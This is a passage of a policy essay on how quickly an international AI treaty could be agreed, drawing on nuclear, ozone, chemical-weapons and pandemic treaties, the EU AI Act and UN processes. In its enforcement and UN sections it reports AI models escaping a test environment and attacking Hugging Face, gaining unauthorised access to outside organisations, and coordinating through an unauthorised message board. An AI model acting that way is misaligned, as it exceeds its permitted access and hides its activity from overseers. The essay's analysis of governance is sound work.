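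If talks on AI opened in January 2027 and went at the pace of the notification convention, an agreement would bind its parties by April 2027. It would take until December 2031 at the pace of the test ban, December 2033 at the pace of the ozone treaties, and February 2044 at the pace of the chemical weapons treaty. Dwarkesh Patel forecasts expert-level AI by 2030, and only the pace of the notification convention would put an agreement in force before then. Every pace except that of the chemical weapons treaty would do so before 2040, Ege Erdil's median date for full automation.

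### The Baruch Plan and the test ban

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to stop making them and dispose of its stock once a system of international control was working. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's delegate, presented the plan at the first meeting of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a weapon, and would license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

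Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, and would discuss controls afterwards. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto. On 30 December 1946 the commission endorsed Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

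The order of steps mattered because it decided who would carry the risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its bomb project while the United States kept its weapons for a transition of uncertain length. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check on the others. Neither plan was adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Slowness did not cause the failure, since Baruch spoke only ten months after Hiroshima and a committee of officials and scientists had already worked out the technical side in detail.

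The Partial Test Ban Treaty took much longer. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, and its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Protests against fallout spread, and in October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on ending all nuclear tests. The talks stalled over underground explosions, which instruments could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet soil, which the Soviets regarded as a cover for spying. By early 1963, as Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026), they disagreed only on the number of inspections, with the Americans wanting seven a year and the Soviets offering three.

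The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never agreed on the number of on-site inspections for a full ban on nuclear tests. Instead, they left underground tests out of the treaty and banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each state could detect explosions with its own aircraft and sensors, without sending inspectors abroad. The United States and Britain had proposed a draft of such a partial ban in August 1962, and two months later the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both sides. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and agreed on the text in ten days. The treaty required ratification by only three states and entered into force 66 days after they signed it.

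The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not achieve very much because it left out underground tests, the hardest part to agree on. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and carried out more of them after 1963 than before. France and China did not join, and they kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. A comprehensive ban opened for signature only in 1996, and it has still not entered into force because some of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so.

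### Chernobyl and the ozone layer

The Soviet government did not publicly announce the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 26 April 1986 until two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. That July, government experts met at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna and drafted two conventions in under four weeks. One requires a state to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross its borders, and the other sets out how states request and provide help. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states, so it took effect a month after the signing ceremony.

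The experts could build on guidelines the agency had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. But the conventions were easy to accept mainly because they ask for little: no state had to close a reactor or admit an inspector. Governments took longer to agree on how safe a reactor should be. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996. Even that treaty relies on states reviewing one another's reports.

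The Montreal Protocol is more impressive because it restricted a profitable industry. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments began negotiating a framework convention in January 1982 and signed it in Vienna in March 1985, but it committed them to little beyond research and cooperation. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments began negotiating limits on CFCs in December 1986 and agreed on the protocol nine and a half months later.

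Few companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's production. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and manufacturers had found cheap replacements for that use. Substitutes for refrigeration were more expensive and not yet on the market, so producers had reason to welcome a rule that would create demand for them. American industry endorsed international limits in 1986. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made staying out costly. It needed ratification by eleven states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption, so it could not take effect without the largest consumers, but no single small state could block it.

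Governments signed the Montreal Protocol shortly before measurements firmly tied the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs. Of the six cases, it is the closest to a treaty against ASI in one respect: states accepted real costs because of a forecast. However, the hole had already been observed, and states were giving up only a coolant.

### Chemical weapons and pandemics

Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and ten years later the Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons. It did not ban making or storing them, and many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. A ban on possession took most of the century because it meant checking an industry that makes fertiliser, plastics and medicines from some of the same ingredients as the weapons. The states negotiating biological disarmament dropped verification and finished the Biological Weapons Convention by 1972. They insisted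 on verification for chemical weapons, and the conference in Geneva did not set up a working group on them until March 1980.

For most of the 1980s, negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention disagreed over inspections. The Soviet Union refused to let foreign inspectors in on demand until August 1987. The United States had proposed such inspections in 1984, but by 1991 it wanted states to be able to shield sensitive sites from them. During the negotiations, Iraq used gas against Iran and, in March 1988, against the Kurdish town of Halabja. Negotiators finished the text in September 1992, after the Cold War had ended, and 130 states signed it within three days in January 1993.

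The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to enter into force after it opened for signature, because it needed 65 ratifications and then a further 180 days. Neither the United States nor Russia could hold it up alone. Once the date was fixed at 29 April 1997, the United States faced exclusion from the new inspectorate's governing body and restrictions on its trade in certain chemicals if it had not joined by then. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never put states under similar pressure, because it cannot enter into force until 44 specific states have all ratified it.

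Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided to negotiate a pandemic agreement in December 2021 and adopted the text on 20 May 2025. They managed this by leaving the hardest question, how countries would share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs that come from studying them, to an annex. Countries still cannot sign or ratify the agreement because they must finish the annex first, and the talks have been extended (WHO, 2026).

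Poorer countries remember that rich ones bought up the first Covid-19 vaccines, and they want guaranteed access before they hand over samples or genetic data. According to NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), some want to keep the data in a database open only to users who have signed a contract with WHO. Wealthy countries have agreed that 20% of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to WHO, but they object that contracts for data would slow research when speed matters most. James Love, who directs the nonprofit Knowledge Ecology International, suggests leaving the data open and requiring a contract only from companies that want to sell a resulting product. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, which represents developing countries' interests, replies that a company could by then refuse to sign.

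An eighth round of talks on the annex ended without consensus in September 2026. Delegates were still debating which pathogens it should cover, and some saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November, the member states confirmed May 2027 as their target for finishing the annex (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, estimated in May 2026 that it could be two to three years from taking effect (Free Malaysia Today, *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty*, 2026). The United States has left WHO and is making its own deals with individual countries, which could undermine the annex, according to NPR.

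Covid-19 was a visible disaster that killed millions of people. It led governments to negotiate, but it also left poorer countries with a grievance that now holds up the annex. An AI treaty could stall in the same way if countries without frontier models had to accept limits without a firm claim on the benefits.

### What the fast treaties had ready

The ten days in Moscow are an encouraging precedent only for governments that have already done the preparatory work. Diplomats had argued about test bans for almost five years, and scientists had spent much of that time studying what seismographs could detect. The Montreal negotiators could build on a two-year-old convention, and those who met after Chernobyl had the agency's guidelines. In each case, a crisis or a leader's change of mind let governments quickly finish work on which officials had been making slow progress.

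This suggests that, for AI, how much governments prepare before the final round of negotiations matters more than how long that round takes. A serious AI accident might make leaders willing to sign a treaty within weeks, but if nobody had worked out what to limit and how to check it, they would probably sign whatever was easy to agree on, as they did in 1986. Preparation is not enough, though. The Baruch Plan had good technical groundwork but failed because the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other.

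### How closely does AI resemble these cases?

In a working paper that first appeared in December 2025, Dasdan compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI harder to control on most of them. The entries are Dasdan's own qualitative judgements, with no measurements behind them. In shortened form they are:

| | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
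|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Motives for development | Mainly military | Mainly military | Military and economic together |
| Separating civilian from military use | Possible to a limited extent | Limited, but enrichment is partly visible | Impossible |
| Verification | Inspectors visit chemical plants; no system for biology | Inspectors can track materials | Hard for software, partly possible for large computing sites |
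| Effect on reputation | Taboo | Stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying |
| Time | Decades to a full treaty | Decades to a full treaty | Perhaps a shorter window |

Dasdan considers the mixing of civilian and military AI the most important barrier, because a state that restricted its military AI would also have to restrict its economy. Dasdan cites Ukraine as an example of rivalry overtaking talks. It made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, after years of international discussion about governing such weapons. Russia and Ukraine had no agreement on drones, so the example does not show whether one would have held.

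Counting the rows makes AI look worse than it should. The first three rows follow largely from one fact, that the same models serve armies and companies. "None" also seems too strong an entry for substitutes if the treaty is aimed specifically at ASI, because companies could keep selling the AI they have, which would meet many of their customers' needs, much as fridges kept working without CFCs. The last row compares how long past treaties took with an estimate of how long states will have, which Dasdan calls a conjecture.

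The table also omits a factor that favours agreement. An ASI that escaped control would threaten its maker as well as other countries, while a nuclear bomb mostly threatens the country it is aimed at. Armies found biological weapons easier to renounce partly because a disease can spread back to the side that released it. Whether this helps with AI depends on whether governments believe in the danger, because without that belief they face a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt.

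*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) argues that fear of nuclear war led states to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency that they would otherwise have found too expensive or intrusive. President Kennedy reportedly thought that the Cuban Missile Crisis had carried at least a one in three chance of such a war. The paper assumes that governments willing to negotiate a limit on AI would be about as afraid. This may be right about governments that are already negotiating, but it does not explain what would lead them to start. The inspections are also a weaker precedent than they seem, because an AI limit would have to bind the leading powers from the start. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires inspections of states without nuclear weapons but exempts the five that it recognises as having them. The United States and the Soviet Union did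 not let each other inspect missile bases until their treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which they signed in December 1987.

Some people who work on military AI are more optimistic. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls the long experience with nuclear weapons policy a "satisfactory template" for AI arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the wider literature and finds that where formal verification looks intractable, scholars draw on other parts of the nuclear record, such as shared norms, confidence-building measures and networks of experts. These helped prepare for a treaty before 1963, when Soviet and Western scientists discussed test bans at the Pugwash conferences, but they did not restrain either side on their own.

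Nuclear arms control, the template for AI treaties, has itself weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that a return to the old treaties is unlikely now that there are three nuclear "peers" instead of two. It sees better prospects for agreements on AI in nuclear forces, because worry about AI has already led to modest cooperation outside formal arms control. Such agreements could prevent an accidental war, but they would not slow anyone's work on superintelligence.

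Mahmood (2026) argues in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that past arms control succeeded only between equals. That is too strong, since the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when they signed the test ban. But the Soviet Union had a working deterrent by then and none in 1946, which may be the difference that matters. In this respect, conditions for an AI agreement are better than they were for the Baruch Plan. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, whereas in June 1946 the Soviet Union was more than three years from its first nuclear test. If AI development halted today, China would have to accept a smaller gap than the Soviet Union would have in 1946, and both sides would already have capable models.

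How long an AI agreement would take therefore depends mostly on what it requires. A duty to warn other governments of serious AI incidents resembles the notification convention and could plausibly be agreed in months. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* favours keeping the dialogue between the two countries separate from negotiations over limits on AI models, which would fit the pattern of less demanding agreements taking less time. A limit on training is closer to the chemical weapons treaty, since inspectors would have to enter a valuable and secretive industry. It might be agreed faster, because few companies train frontier models and only a handful make the chips. An international authority that owned or licensed all dangerous AI work would resemble the Baruch Plan, and no state has yet accepted such an arrangement for a technology it considered vital.

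### Forecasts of an AI treaty

Forecasters have mostly expected a long wait. In December 2024, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, showed a 35% chance that the United States and China would sign such a treaty before 2030, 58% before 2035 and 70% before 2040. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* put the chance that both countries would be party to such a treaty at 16% for 2030 and 25% for 2035. These figures are probably lower partly because being party to a treaty is a stricter condition than signing it, and many signed treaties have waited years for ratification. Only 22 people had made the August forecast, so it is a rough guide.

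In June 2026, a group of 144 forecasters gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. This forecast is listed alongside Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 5% chance that the United States would sign a ban on autonomous weapons before 2031.

Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, a small prediction market that uses play money, gives a 23% chance of an enforced moratorium by the end of 2033. That is surprisingly high compared with the Metaculus figures, even allowing for the later deadline, but the market has so few traders that it deserves little weight. The Metaculus forecasts all predate the autumn 2026 talks between the United States and China, and forecasters who had followed those talks might give different odds.

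## Europe's binding law: the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

Two binding texts from Europe show how fast many states can agree on rules for AI. The AI Act is a law of the European Union (EU), whose 27 member states have given its institutions the power to legislate for all of them. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 members. Countries outside Europe can also join the treaty. The Act took three years and three months from proposal to entry into force, and another two years passed before anyone could punish a frontier model developer for breaking it. Negotiators finished the convention sooner, but in mid-2026 it still had no date for entry into force.

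### From proposal to law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and set strict conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applications or deciding who gets a loan. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because they have many different uses. National governments had begun to discuss general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but the joint position they adopted a week later left the Commission to settle most of the details later.

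ChatGPT's popularity made that hard to defend. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on the developers of foundation models, the large models behind such products. The final talks nearly broke down over these duties. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that the developers follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were start-ups trying to catch up with American companies. The compromise of 9 December 2023 put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most powerful. Parliament and the governments approved the text in the spring, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*.

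The EU has advantages that negotiators of a worldwide treaty would lack. Governments can outvote a reluctant member, the law applies in every member state without ratification, and a common court settles disputes. Even with these advantages, a process that began in January 2027 and moved at the AI Act's pace would not produce a law until April 2030, or powers to enforce it against frontier developers until April 2032. The AI Act's first draft was out of date within 19 months, when ChatGPT appeared. But the slow pace also helped, because a law finished in 2022 might have contained hardly any rules for the models that now cause most concern.

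### What frontier developers must do

Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Developers may exceed this threshold by any amount, but doing so brings scrutiny. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can add a smaller model that it considers equally capable. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms improve, without a new law, unless Parliament or the governments object within a few months. The Montreal Protocol's limits are adjustable in a similar way.

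*Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives developers above the line four main duties. They must test their models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes loss of control among the risks they must address, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents.

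These phrases are vague, so independent experts drafted a code of practice that spells out what they require. A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it complies, while one that does not must convince the Commission by other means. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer sets out in advance which levels of risk it will accept. It chooses these levels itself, but the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, can dispute them. The developer must also send the AI Office a report when it releases a model, and has five days to report if a model's weights leak or the model copies them out itself.

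The experts were supposed to finish the code by May 2025 but published it on 10 July. On 18 July, the European Commission published guidelines on which companies the rules cover, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The duties began to apply on 2 August. Most of the relevant developers have signed the code, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

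For the first year, the Commission could only talk to developers about their compliance. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, evaluate a model and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. *Article 93*, in the Commission's edition, also allows it to request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under *Article 101*, a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion.

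### The first months of enforcement

Two incidents have already tested the Act. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

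The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies worldwide received one (MLex, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting cited by Constantin. In September a Commission spokesman said the EU could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this threat as new in connection with actual incidents. In November the Commission was still asking the two companies how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

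Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. The first claim conflicts with Article 93, which covers requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Act's penalty for ignoring such a request is a fine, and a company that expected to win a race to ASI might pay it rather than comply.

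Enforcement of the AI Act may be limited more by staff than by legal powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU had to ask for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU could now fine Anthropic for blocking an evaluation, but its evaluators would still have to understand the model. In an open letter to EU leaders described by Uuk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories warn that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They call for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for instance on how much compute a developer has used.

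### The digital omnibus

In November 2025, before most of the Act applied, the Commission proposed to delay part of it in a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. A deal expected in April 2026 was delayed by disagreements over product-safety law, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied.

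| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
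| Ban on apps that make sexual deepfakes | None | 2 December 2026 |

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay of the high-risk rules to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. This explanation is plausible. Gao notes that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement.

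Competitiveness was the other motive, and the EU said so openly. The governments' announcement, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) as *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the package to two 2024 reports on Europe's weak economy by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gained time.

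The role of American pressure is harder to judge. Vice President Vance attacked European AI rules in Paris in February 2025, and President Trump has repeatedly threatened tariffs over European regulation of American technology companies. During the parliamentary debate, the Greens and the Left said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. But the campaign for simpler rules began before Trump returned to office, and the omnibus did not change the timetable for frontier models, although those rules fall mainly on American companies. If American objections had been decisive, those rules would probably have been the first to be relaxed. Pressure could still affect how boldly the Commission uses its powers. Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion under a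 different law in July 2026, The Next Web reports.

The omnibus took eight months, compared with 39 for the Act itself. The EU can evidently legislate quickly when it has a fixed deadline and the change is narrow. Tightening the rules for frontier models could in principle be as fast, though companies would be less likely to ask for it.

### The Council of Europe convention

A Council of Europe committee first met to negotiate the AI convention in April 2022, after two years of preparatory work. Besides the 46 members and the EU, 11 other countries took part, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. China did not, and the Council had expelled Russia a few weeks before the first meeting for invading Ukraine. The committee finished the text in March 2024, and the treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Ten parties signed that day, including the United States,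 Britain and the EU, according to Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI*.

The convention requires its parties to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks of AI systems and provide remedies for people whose rights those systems have violated. They report to a conference of all the parties, which has no inspectors and cannot impose fines.

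Even these modest duties have large exceptions. The treaty does not cover national defence. A government need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The treaty also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy.

Negotiators argued longest about private companies. The United States wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies unless a government chose to go further, while the EU wanted companies covered too. Under the compromise, the treaty's rules apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party must "address" the risks, either by applying the treaty's rules or by taking other measures it considers suitable, and it declares which it has chosen. The Dutch Treaty Database's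 *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that the EU made its declaration when it ratified. A government that relies on voluntary commitments from its companies could argue that these are enough to meet its obligation.

The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, 20 months after signing, the Council of Europe (2026) announced. Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, and its ratification covers its 27 member states, so the three members have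 to come from the other 19, such as Britain, Norway or Ukraine. After Albania signed in June 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database still listed no date for entry into force. By the time the treaty takes effect, at least about four and a half years will have passed since the first negotiating session, even though it requires little of its parties.

### What either would do about ASI

Neither text mentions superintelligence, but the AI Act comes closer to addressing it. Its preamble lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible systemic risks. A developer that sells in Europe has to look for such risks, and the Commission could order it to fix them. The Act does not prevent a company from training a superintelligence if it has done the required tests and paperwork.

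The Act's main gap is that it exempts research, testing and development of models before a company puts them on the market. A laboratory could build a dangerous model and use it for its own research for months while outsiders argued about whether the law applied. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was too uncertain, and that the risk begins when the technology exists, not when the public gets access to it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that escapes into the real world.

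Uuk's reading seems sensible for agents that have already escaped, since the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It is less useful for a model that stays inside the company and designs its successor. The preamble suggests the Act does not cover a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights in the EU. If AI research speeds up mainly inside laboratories, as METR found at Anthropic, the most important models may be those companies have the least legal duty to disclose to Europe.

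The Act also excludes AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes. Neither the Act nor the convention would cover a state that built an ASI to gain a military advantage, which is the case that worries Katzke and Futerman. And a recall works only while the developer can still switch the model off and nobody else has a copy.

The convention adds very little. It requires each party to consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but a party can decide against either. Since research and national security are largely exempt, the treaty would rarely apply to an ASI project before the system was in use.

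### Do European rules spread abroad?

Supporters of the AI Act argue that it can influence the whole world because companies want to sell to the EU's 450 million people. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect. A company that must follow strict rules in a large market may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere, and foreign governments may later copy them. The usual example is the EU's 2016 data protection law, since many countries have passed similar laws after it.

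Frontier AI fits the first part of the argument fairly well. The Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are headquartered, as the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web. Training a separate model for Europe would be extremely expensive, so what a developer learns from a test done for the AI Office also applies to the model it sells in America. South Korea has also passed an AI law that, like the Act, puts extra duties on high-risk uses and on models above a compute threshold.

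But a developer can easily release the same model on different terms in different places. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from Europe, citing uncertainty about regulation, and Apple delayed several AI features there. Developers can likewise report to regulators and admit inspectors only in Europe. The threat of losing European customers also matters little to an army, or to a company that keeps its best model for its own research.

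When the convention opened for signature, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, declared that the AI Act "goes global", as Eunews reported. She exaggerated, because the convention lets Canada, Japan or any other party deal with private companies in its own way. The omnibus suggests that other countries also influence the EU, since fear of falling behind America and China helped persuade it to delay its own rules. In November 2026 the EU renewed its push for a global agreement, hoping that the midterm elections had weakened Trump, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The renewed push suggests that the EU's market cannot set global rules by itself.

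The Act's technical groundwork seems more likely to spread. Other governments could adopt its compute threshold and incident-reporting deadlines and learn from its evaluators' experience, much as the Chernobyl conventions built on existing guidelines. This would require the AI Office to learn how to check what developers tell it, and other governments would need access to what it learns. Because the Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets, sharing the details with the United States or China would probably need a separate agreement.

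## United Nations bodies, AI summits and voluntary declarations

Outside Europe, governments have dealt with frontier AI mainly through summits, United Nations (UN) bodies and declarations, none of which limits AI development under international law. A declaration can be ready in weeks because parliaments don't have to ratify it and inspectors won't check whether signatories comply. The table lists six declarations.

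| Declaration | Date | States | United States | China | What the states promised or asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 and the EU | Signed | Signed | Study the risks together |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Propose shared risk thresholds |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | About 60 | Refused | Signed | Make AI inclusive and sustainable |
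| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | More than 80 | Signed | Signed | Cooperate voluntarily, mostly on access to AI |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | 20 and the European Commission | Did not sign | Did not sign | Explore creating an international institution |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | 6, then 9 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Set up a common framework for evaluating models |

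### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The signatories of its declaration, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together, but each remained free to choose its own policy. More usefully, Britain and the United States set up public institutes to test frontier models, and governments backed an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

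Companies made the firmest promise at any of the summits. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, promised to define an intolerable level of risk and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep below it. But each company chose its own level, and nobody had the power to check compliance. Ministers from 27 countries said they would work on shared thresholds before the next summit, but they had agreed on none when it opened.

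That summit, in Paris in February 2025, gave more attention to jobs, energy and access to AI than to catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement and gave different reasons. Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address the harder questions of national security. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity. So the American refusal to sign is poor evidence that the statement was demanding.

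A year later, the United States did sign the New Delhi declaration, which describes voluntary projects and sets no limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, so he evidently saw no conflict between that position and signing the declaration. Developers, who had promised in Seoul not to build a model that was too dangerous, promised in New Delhi to share statistics on how people use their models and to test them in more languages.

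### The UN's panel and dialogue

UN members decided in September 2024 to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, and took until August 2025 to agree on the terms. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not government delegates. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They summarise existing research on AI's capabilities and risks, much as the UN's climate panel does for climate research. They may not prescribe policy, and military AI is outside their mandate.

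The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments, companies and researchers. The General Assembly set the first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Each session ends with a summary by the two co-chairs, so governments don't have to negotiate a text that commits them to anything.

The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States called the panel an overreach. A majority of the Assembly can therefore create a UN body over American objections, but it cannot impose rules on American companies, because the Assembly's resolutions on such matters do not bind states.

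In September 2026 the panel, co-chaired by Bengio, published a brief on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The brief covered the July attack on Hugging Face and described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). It came out two months after the attack, which is quick for a UN body, and it gave every government the same account of the incident. But the panel cannot require companies to hand over evidence, which is a problem when the best evidence of danger is inside the laboratories, as METR found at Anthropic.

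The Dialogue has produced less. In late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging states to use both bodies "to build effective cooperation", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

### The red lines deadline

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI behaviours and uses to prohibit, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and systems that copy themselves without permission, but they left governments to choose the red lines.

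By 5 December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, there was no agreement on red lines, and treaty talks had not opened. The deadline was ambitious but not absurd. The call allowed fifteen months, and the Montreal negotiators had needed less than ten, though they had a convention to build on.

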